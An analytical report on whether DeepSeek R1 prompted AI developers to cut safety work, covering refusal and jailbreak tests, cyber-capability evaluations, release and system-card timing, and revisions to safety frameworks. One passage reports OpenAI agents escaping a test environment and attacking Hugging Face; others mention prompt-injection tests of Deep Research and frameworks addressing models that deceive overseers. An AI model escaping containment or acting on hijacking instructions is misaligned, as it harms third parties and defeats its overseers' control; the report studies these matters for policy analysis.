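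Seven months later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a test of R1-0528 in *Questions for the Record* (2025), a set of written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The test used 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

Claude therefore did not refuse about half of the questions. That is hard to reconcile with the statement by the member of Congress whose question Clark was answering, who had said that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. A count of refusals also does not measure whether the answers were correct, or detailed enough to help anyone make a weapon.

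Clark wrote that the R1 models could not do anything that would create "materially new national security risks". R1-0528 was better than the original R1 at cybersecurity tasks but about the same in biology. Clark still warned that a model without inhibitions could help people with harmful aims work more efficiently.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Clark used the results to argue for stronger export controls and more government testing. This interest is a reason to discount the contrast in refusals, since Anthropic chose the questions and reported only a summary. The finding that R1's abilities were unremarkable is easier to trust, because it would not have helped Anthropic persuade Congress to worry about DeepSeek.

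In Cisco's tests, almost every attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 405B, which had been free to download since July 2024. Anyone who wanted a powerful model that would answer harmful questions could already get one, so R1 mainly added the ability to reason. Guo and colleagues wrote that R1's better reasoning made the dangerous plans it produced when jailbroken, such as plans for making explosives, more feasible, but they did not publish a measurement of how much more.

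None of these tests measured R1's marginal risk directly. Researchers could measure it by giving volunteers a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, with half using R1 and the other half using only tools that were available before it. Without such an experiment, the best evidence is Anthropic's judgement that R1 added nothing material, and Anthropic had reason to find the opposite. R1 was very compliant, but it probably added little to what a malicious person could already do.

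### Later Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models released since R1 have varied in how readily they comply with harmful requests, but DeepSeek's record did not improve much. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

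Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was more resistant to misuse. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a public jailbreak. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI explained that these tasks did not look openly malicious. Security professionals write exploits too, so it is hard to tell from the request whether the user is an attacker or a defender.

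The larger change has been in the models' capabilities. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's computer network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

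The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack. K3 was also far behind the best models at writing exploits. They gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. But K3's safeguards did not prevent the attempts, and no published test of R1 had found anything close to this level of ability. The clearest evidence of danger so far is about hacking, although Amodei's warning that models might become dangerous by 2026 concerned biology.

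Moonshot responded to this problem in K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises while keeping general programming skills. This protects an open-weight model better than refusals do, because users can strip out refusals and recover the ability behind them, whereas teaching the model an ability it never learned takes data and skill.

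The removals had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without the removals scored 90.5% (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). K3 had scored 33.3% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The removals therefore reduced the improvement over K3 from 57 points to 48, or by about a sixth. A model that is good at programming evidently learns much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary code.

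Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard measures marginal risk, because it compares a new model with the best existing ones instead of setting a fixed limit on danger. K3.1 Pro met it easily. Moonshot ranked the best closed models above its own, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on the same test. The weakness of such a standard is that once one developer publishes a more dangerous model, the others can publish equally dangerous ones and still meet it.

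### What a careful developer had reason to change

The tests of R1 gave developers of closed models very little reason to weaken their safeguards against serious harm. A freely available model that refuses nothing makes other companies' refusals pointless only for tasks it can do well. If R1 could explain a piece of textbook chemistry, OpenAI protected no one by having o1 refuse to explain it. But if a new OpenAI model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen and R1 could not, OpenAI's safeguards mattered as much as they had before R1.

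A developer therefore needed to know what rival open-weight models could do, which mattered much more than how often they refused. It could find out by running the same tests of dangerous capabilities on them as on its own models, with safeguards switched off or removed as far as possible. Anthropic tested R1's capabilities soon after its release, and Clark's answers show that the company tested the May update too. A developer that skipped these tests might drop a safeguard that still protected people, or keep refusing requests that a free model would answer just as well.

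R1 also gave developers reason to expect that their safeguards would protect the public for less time. Amodei wanted export controls to give American companies a two-year lead, and he suggested to Schneider that they might spend six months of it making their systems safe. Open-weight models are only three to eight months behind, so six months is most or all of the actual lead. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can use the months before open-weight models catch up to help those at risk prepare, for example by letting software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers have anything similar.

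For companies that publish model weights, as Meta did and OpenAI later would, the main lesson was to judge a model by what it can do after someone has removed its refusals. This means developers have to make the important decisions before release, and some of them, like Moonshot's choice of training data, before training.

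## Did developers release models faster or test them less?

On 27 January 2025, Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases but did not name them. Outsiders can check such a promise only for models whose release dates were announced before R1 came out. If a company released such a model early, it may have hurried because of R1, whereas a release on the planned day was close to R1's by coincidence.

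Testing is harder to check because most of it isn't public. Developers usually publish their safety results in a document called a system card or model card. A late card may mean that the tests were unfinished, or only that nobody had written them up.

The table lists major releases from December 2024 to August 2025. A dash means that the developer had given no public date before R1.

| Model | Date promised before R1 | Released | Safety card |
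|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | Released before R1 | 5 December 2024 | Same day |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | End of January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Same day |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | – | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | – | 24 February 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | – | 27 February 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | – | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
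| Llama 4 (Meta) | Early 2025 | 5 April 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | – | 14 April 2025 | None |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Shortly after o3-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | – | 22 May 2025 | Same day |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | – | 5 August 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | – | 7 August 2025 | Same day |

None of the models with a previously announced release date came out before that date. OpenAI released o3 eleven weeks after o3-mini, a long gap for a model that was due "shortly" afterward. Altman had cancelled o3's separate release in February, then reversed that decision in April. GPT-5 was also slow to arrive. In February Altman said it would come in "weeks/months", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, but it came out in August.

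OpenAI had five launches in the eleven weeks from o3-mini to o3. At the TED conference in April 2025, Altman's host remarked that new models were coming out "pretty much every other week" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). But OpenAI had also moved fast before R1, and in December 2024 it held a series of announcements called "12 Days of OpenAI".

### o3-mini

Many people took o3-mini to be OpenAI's response to R1. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #47* that OpenAI "responded to DeepSeek-R1 by releasing o3-mini".

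OpenAI set its target date for o3-mini a month before R1 came out. On 20 December 2024, Altman announced o3 and o3-mini and expected to release o3-mini by the end of January, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), published the same day, invited safety researchers to apply to test it. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman thanked those researchers on X and wrote that OpenAI had "finalized a version" and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks". Windows Central's *"It's very good": Sam Altman says OpenAI will launch o3 mini* (2025) quotes the post in full, and Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* reported the same plan.

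OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, exactly two weeks after that post, so R1 did not bring the release forward. R1 might have stopped OpenAI from delaying o3-mini, as the company later did with o3 and GPT-5, but there is no evidence of this.

R1 could hardly have shortened the testing of o3-mini either, since OpenAI had finalized the model before R1 was released. Outside researchers had at most four weeks, including Christmas, between the invitation and the final version. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had assessed the model's risks in the same way as o1's, and it published the system card on the day of release. The Center for AI Safety noted that o3-mini was OpenAI's first model to reach "medium" risk for autonomy, the second of four levels. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy models rated medium or below.

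### Deep Research

Deep Research is more likely to have been released early because of R1. It is an agent, originally run on an early version of o3, that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a long report with references. OpenAI had given no release date for it. The company launched it for subscribers paying $200 a month on 2 February, six days after Altman promised earlier releases.

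OpenAI released its Deep Research tool without a system card. The newsletter essay *We're in Deep Research* described an obvious impression that OpenAI had rushed the tool out because of R1, but called this "completely unstated and not at all confirmed". Another possible reason for the timing is that Google had launched a similar tool, also called Deep Research, in December.

OpenAI told the essay's author that it had tested the model before launch, rated it medium risk, and would publish the card when it gave access to subscribers on the $20 plan. It published the card 23 days after the launch, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, recorded that those subscribers began to get Deep Research the same day.

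In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for "all new significant model public releases". The Center for AI Safety thought the launch appeared to break this promise, because it was the first time the public could use the full o3. OpenAI argued that a release only to its most expensive tier was too limited to count. The essay objected that anyone could pay the $200. The objection is fair, since the price would not deter someone seriously planning to cause harm, although the limit of 100 queries a month did reduce use.

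OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) repeats the company's statement that it ran safety tests and risk evaluations before the first launch. It adds that OpenAI "took the time before broadening the release" for further human probing and automated tests of some risks, so part of the testing took place while paying customers were already using the product. At the launch, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had asked whether OpenAI had so far run only automated tests, and whether it would stop the deployment if later tests gave a "high" score.

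The card held information that outside researchers could have used during those 23 days. One external tester got Deep Research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI also tested whether instructions hidden in online material could hijack the agent. In the worst case, an attack succeeded in 5 of 27 attempts against a version without the new safeguards, compared with 1 of 38 against the released version. These test results are encouraging, and OpenAI would have risked little by publishing them at once if it already had them.

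### Free access, price and visible reasoning

R1's influence is easier to see in the terms on which OpenAI offered o3-mini than in its release date. Altman's post of 17 January did not mention free users, and Windows Central thought it unclear whether they would get the model. On 23 January, three days after R1's release, Altman announced that they would (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users*, 2025). ChatGPT's free users had never had a reasoning model, while DeepSeek was offering R1 for free on its website. Microsoft made o1 free to all users of its Copilot assistant at about the same time (*OpenAI launches new o3-mini reasoning model with a free ChatGPT version*). OpenAI also tripled the daily message limit for its $20 subscribers, from 50 with o1-mini to 150 with o3-mini.

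OpenAI charged developers $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini. That was twice what DeepSeek charged for R1 but less than a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1. OpenAI presented the price as part of a long trend, writing that its price per token had fallen by 95% since GPT-4. It published o3-mini's price only on release, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lowered it in response to R1.

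On 6 February OpenAI began showing users a fuller account of o3-mini's chain of thought. Unlike DeepSeek, it still showed only a summary and withheld the raw text, partly so that competitors could not train on it. Deep Research worked in a similar way, with a second model summarising the first one's reasoning.

None of this reduced the testing of o3-mini. But free access makes that testing more important, because any flaw the testers miss reaches many more people at once.

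### The Financial Times report

The main evidence that OpenAI tested its models less comes from a Financial Times report of 10 April 2025. Eight people who had tested OpenAI's models, as staff or for outside organisations, told the newspaper they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a summary of the report. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI gave some testers less than a week for o3. One o3 tester called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

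The sources also had complaints about the methods:

- OpenAI had committed itself to training special versions of its models to find out how much they could help with, for example, a biological weapon. This takes custom data and outside experts. It had done so only with older, less capable models, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported. The safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for o3-mini itself.
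- Some tests used "checkpoints", intermediate versions that OpenAI went on to change before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made testing quicker. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The company also pointed out that no standard requires the special training.

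The automation argument has some merit. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a company that tests a model throughout development needs less time at the end. OpenAI wrote in the Deep Research card that it ran evaluations throughout training, with "a final sweep" before launch. It had also been working with versions of o3 since at least December, so the testers' "days" do not cover all the testing o3 received. But automation helps least with the kind of problem that took GPT-4's testers two months to find, because someone has to think of the danger before a program can check for it.

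The report also depends on anonymous sources, who may have been the most unhappy of OpenAI's testers. Still, eight sources is a good number for a story of this kind, and OpenAI did not deny that testers had less time. It is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI gave its testers less time than in 2023, but not that it cut its overall testing by as much as "months to days" suggests.

The link to R1 is much weaker. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* attributes the rush to competition and gives DeepSeek as an example. The Decoder's summary and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* instead list Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

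Complaints about rushed safety testing also began before R1. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* discussed the report alongside earlier complaints about GPT-4o, whose safety tests OpenAI had reportedly squeezed into about a week in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left that month and said that safety had taken a back seat to products. A comparison between GPT-4 and o3 covers two years of growing competition, and R1 had been out for less than three months of that time.

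### Late and missing safety reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card four days after the Financial Times story. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and so did not need one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released two days later with a system card, did outperform GPT-4.1 on many tests. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a full safety evaluation. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that better performance made a report more necessary.

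OpenAI (2025) still published a system card for GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet, on the day of release. The company also had a lapse before R1. In December 2024, according to TechCrunch, it issued a safety report with test results from a different version of the model than the one it released.

Google's delay was more serious because it involved the company's best model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March as a "preview" and told reporters on 2 April that a safety report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published one a week later. They listed three sets of promises that Google seemed to have broken: its commitments to the White House in July 2023, a G7 code of conduct from that October, and the commitments it signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google also did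 not answer when they asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government's testing institute.

Transformer said the silence mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model, and was six pages long. In it, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a detailed technical report once the model was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested that Google either had not finished its tests when it released the model or had a new policy of holding back the results until the full launch (Kahn and Nolan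 (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It had told Nolan and Kahn that the model was tested before release, which fits Bankston's second explanation, but outsiders could not check this.

Complaints continued after Google ended the delay by publishing *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the longer technical report it had promised. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledges. They wrote that the model's release "sets a dangerous precedent", TIME reported.

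Meta published a model card with Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. Anthropic released its cards on the same day as its models.

Nolan and Kahn blamed the slipping standards on rivalry between the big technology companies and on the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. They did not mention DeepSeek in either article. R1 may have added to the pressure on Google, but so did OpenAI, whose products competed with Google's far more directly.

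### Open weights

The decision to publish a model's weights has little to do with speed, but unlike a product launch it is irreversible.

OpenAI moved slowly toward open weights. Altman made his "wrong side of history" remark in January 2025 and announced on 31 March that OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months. In June he postponed it to later in the summer, and in July he postponed it again for more safety tests, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them before releasing it as gpt-oss on 5 August, more than six months after R1.

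R1 probably influenced OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, since Altman's remark came eleven days after R1's release, though business customers wanted open models anyway. The decision loosened OpenAI's controls, because they do not apply to downloaded copies of gpt-oss. But the release was not hasty, and OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

Meta moved in the other direction. In January 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that the news about DeepSeek strengthened his belief in open models. Six months later, he wrote in the short essay *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because AI smarter than humans would raise new safety concerns. On its own, this was a change of wording. Google continued much as before, with closed Gemini models and several generations of small open-weight Gemma models, all listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

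Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). This is the most explicit case of an American company releasing weights because of Chinese competition, though by then the competition came more from Moonshot than from DeepSeek. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was already free to download and scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests, so Ergo probably adds little risk.

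### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic did roughly the opposite of what Altman had promised after R1. It declined to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

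Anthropic's caution in holding back Mythos had some basis, although calling a model too powerful to release also advertises it, and most outsiders could not try Mythos for themselves. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear gain in the ability to find them.

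The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber skills, so the delay used up only part of Anthropic's lead over them. A company with a lead like that can wait without being overtaken, but in January 2025 Altman conceded that OpenAI's lead was shrinking.

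In September 2026, OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that a few weeks earlier, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI then paused some of its training. The accident slowed OpenAI down at a time when its rivals were closer than ever.

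### Whether speed came at the expense of testing

Deep Research is the only release in the table that R1 plausibly brought forward, and even that is a guess without OpenAI's internal schedule. The release of o3-mini only coincided with R1's. GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no publicly announced dates to compare with their actual release dates, and they came out too long after R1 for their timing to be much evidence of its effect.

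Testing got weaker in some places, but not because releases came early. o3 was more than two months late, yet some of its testers had less than a week. gpt-oss was also late, and OpenAI used the delay for more tests. The amount of testing evidently depended on how OpenAI chose to use its time, and it chose differently when the release was irreversible.

The clearest loosening was in disclosure. OpenAI in February 2025 and Google in March and April let the public use important models for about three weeks before publishing the safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing any. OpenAI's shorter testing was probably also a loosening, but it had begun by May 2024, when DeepSeek was still little known outside China.

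## Did the written safety frameworks become stricter or laxer?

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards such a model must have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all had one by the end of February 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since made theirs stricter by adding reports, reviews and some earlier warning levels. But developers have also given themselves more ways to weaken safeguards in response to what a rival has done. Anthropic had such a provision before R1, and Google, Meta and OpenAI published theirs in the three months after it.

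### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which was in force when R1 came out, had four steps:

1. Anthropic named a capability threshold. One was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It tested its models against the threshold, using versions without safety training so that refusals did not hide what a model could do. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.
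3. A model over the threshold needed a stronger set of safeguards called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. This included a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the weights.
4. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

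If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to find an equally good stopgap, withdraw the model or, in the worst case, delete its weights. It also promised that if a model needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training of any equally or more capable model until that security was in place.

Each threshold for "significant help" needs a baseline for comparison. Anthropic compared its models with what an attacker could do using the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. These baselines do not change when a rival publishes a model. A new OpenAI model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would cross the threshold even if a free model could already do the same. The free model can affect only the company's later decision about which safeguards are enough.

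The frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy institute GovAI, notes that they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the five above, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This deadline explains many of the frameworks and updates that appeared just after R1. Google announced its update a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) pointed out, and Meta published its first framework at about the same time. A list compiled in March by the non-profit evaluator METR (2025) also includes frameworks from Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

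### Changes to thresholds and pauses

Under OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). "Post-mitigation" means with safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published twelve weeks after R1, dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings. OpenAI now rates what a model can do without safeguards, and it may deploy a model rated "High" once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

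This was mostly a change of wording. Under both the 2023 and 2025 versions, OpenAI could sell a dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough. The rule for the top rating, "Critical", also stayed much the same. In 2023 OpenAI barred itself from further developing a model that still scored "Critical" with safeguards in place, and in 2025 it promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards strict enough for such a model.

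The list of dangers changed more. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. According to Fortune (2025), this made testing for disinformation risks voluntary rather than mandatory. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, to a list of "research categories" that have no fixed thresholds. Both changes loosened the framework, but OpenAI also tightened it by starting to require a written report on the safeguards for each dangerous model, an idea it credited to Anthropic.

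Google loosened its commitment to pause by replacing "would" with "may" in its safety framework. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests to make sure the model stayed below the dangerous level. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), published on 4 February, fifteen days after R1, the company's response "may involve" such a hold.

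The same update was stricter in other ways. Google now required a "safety case", a written argument that the risk is acceptably low, before the general release of any model that reaches one of its critical levels for misuse. It also added a section on models that might deceive their overseers, and proposed automated monitoring of their chain of thought as the safeguard.

Google's framework became stricter still in April 2026. The new version has lower thresholds that trigger precautions before a risk becomes severe. It also calls for better protection of the model weights against insiders and well-funded criminals, including background checks and a security team on call around the clock. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in a newsletter by GovAI staff, welcomed both changes but found little outside accountability. The framework does not state who can block a release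 or what happens when internal teams disagree. Unlike OpenAI, Google tracks harmful manipulation as a severe risk.

Meta had no safety framework before this one, so publishing it made the company's written policy stricter. Transformer reported that Meta promised not to release a model that gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe, a notable promise from a company that gave its best models away. But the framework covered only hacking and chemical, biological and similar weapons, and left out the danger of a model acting on its own. Meta also set the thresholds at the point where a model "would uniquely enable" an attack and had every ability the attack required. Claudia Wilson of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticised these terms as weak.

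### Anthropic's competitor clause

A competitor clause lets a developer change its safeguards because of what rivals have released or failed to adopt. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had one from the start. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the September 2023 and October 2024 versions.

In 2023 Anthropic said it could imagine a "substantial loosening" of its rules only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

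In October 2024 it replaced this passage with a footnote that set a much lower bar:

- The trigger is any developer that has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and so poses "a serious risk for the world".
- Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small.
- It must then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.
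- There is no limit on how far the safeguards may fall.

The footnote is part of the rules for amending the policy, so the board would also have to approve the change and Anthropic would have to publish it before it took effect.

Anthropic loosened its clause three months before R1, so R1 can't have been the reason. The essay accepted that a company may add little risk if it stays behind a reckless rival, but found that this reasoning doesn't cover a company that tries to beat the rival. That company may have to add a lot of risk, and would need to justify it by what would happen if the rival won.

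In the same revision, Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its ordinary security standard. It said its models were not yet capable enough for copying them to be dangerous.

### Google, Meta and OpenAI after R1

Google's February 2025 clause was the broadest. Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It did not say how many companies had to fall short, promise to announce a change, or set a minimum level for its safeguards. Transformer read the sentence as a plea for regulation, since only a law could make every company adopt the same protocols.

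The framework also had a narrower provision that let Google adjust the recommended security level for a model's weights if, for example, the model could do little that other widely available models could not, and those models had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This is a weak test for a new rival model, which may have caused no known harm only because nobody has had time to misuse it.

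By September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had replaced the broad sentence with a statement that some safeguards work best when the whole industry adopts them. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still allows Google to consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google does not apply this reasoning to deployment safeguards for models that could speed up AI research.

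Google may also judge its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This comparison is almost meaningless when the similar model is open-weight, because anyone can download its weights and any security at all would exceed that standard.

The words "uniquely enable" make Meta's threshold relative to other models, so Meta did not need a separate clause for this. Once a rival's model can enable an attack, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely. Meta's baseline therefore changes with what other available models can do, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's baselines.

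OpenAI's clause, which it announced as one of the main changes in April 2025, has the strictest conditions. A rival must have developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

- finds that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
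- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

The last condition makes OpenAI's clause the only one of the four with a lower limit, which OpenAI said was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The limit works well when the rival model has decent safeguards, but if that model is downloadable and complies with almost any request, even weak filters would be more protective.

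OpenAI can also take rivals into account without having to announce it. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released.

R1 may have encouraged OpenAI to write the clause. OpenAI cites "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" as one reason for updating its framework. But it also had Anthropic's policy as an example to follow, and it says Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which dangers to track. Google published its new policy fifteen days after R1, which was very little time to draft and approve one, and the Paris deadline had been fixed since May.

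### ASL-3 in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its policy required these stronger safeguards because Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for weapons, though it had not established that it did. The safeguards included classifiers that check requests and answers for dangerous content, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter control over the model's weights.

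Anthropic tightened its safeguards four months after R1's release. It did not use R1's lack of refusals as a reason to lower them. That argument would have been weak, because Anthropic judged that R1 did not materially increase the danger.

On 14 May, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard in what Anthropic (2026) calls "a minor revision". The October 2024 policy already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who use great skill to steal the weights for a foreign government. The revised policy excluded all state-compromised insiders, and also sophisticated insiders who act on their own.

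Anthropic gave two reasons. It thought a catastrophe with biological weapons would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on every request was more likely than theft to give them that access. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they made little difference to the risk. The argument has a gap, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

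The timing suggests Anthropic may have been unable to meet the wider standard by the release date, but there is no direct evidence of this. Either way, the change loosened the standard, though it was a smaller change than the activation itself. R1 is an unlikely cause, because a close Chinese rival would be a reason to worry more about insiders who work for a state.

### The end of Anthropic's unconditional pause

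On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version without the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the decision as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all were careful but none gains by being careful alone. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

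One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. These explanations are about competitors in general, and the policy does not single out DeepSeek or China.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do "regardless of what any other company does" from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that companies whose models can automate AI research have security that can withstand most attacks by leading states. For itself, it plans ambitious research towards such security but does not promise to stop if it falls short.

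Some commitments to delay remain, and they depend on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its entire research staff or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. According to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

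- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make this argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

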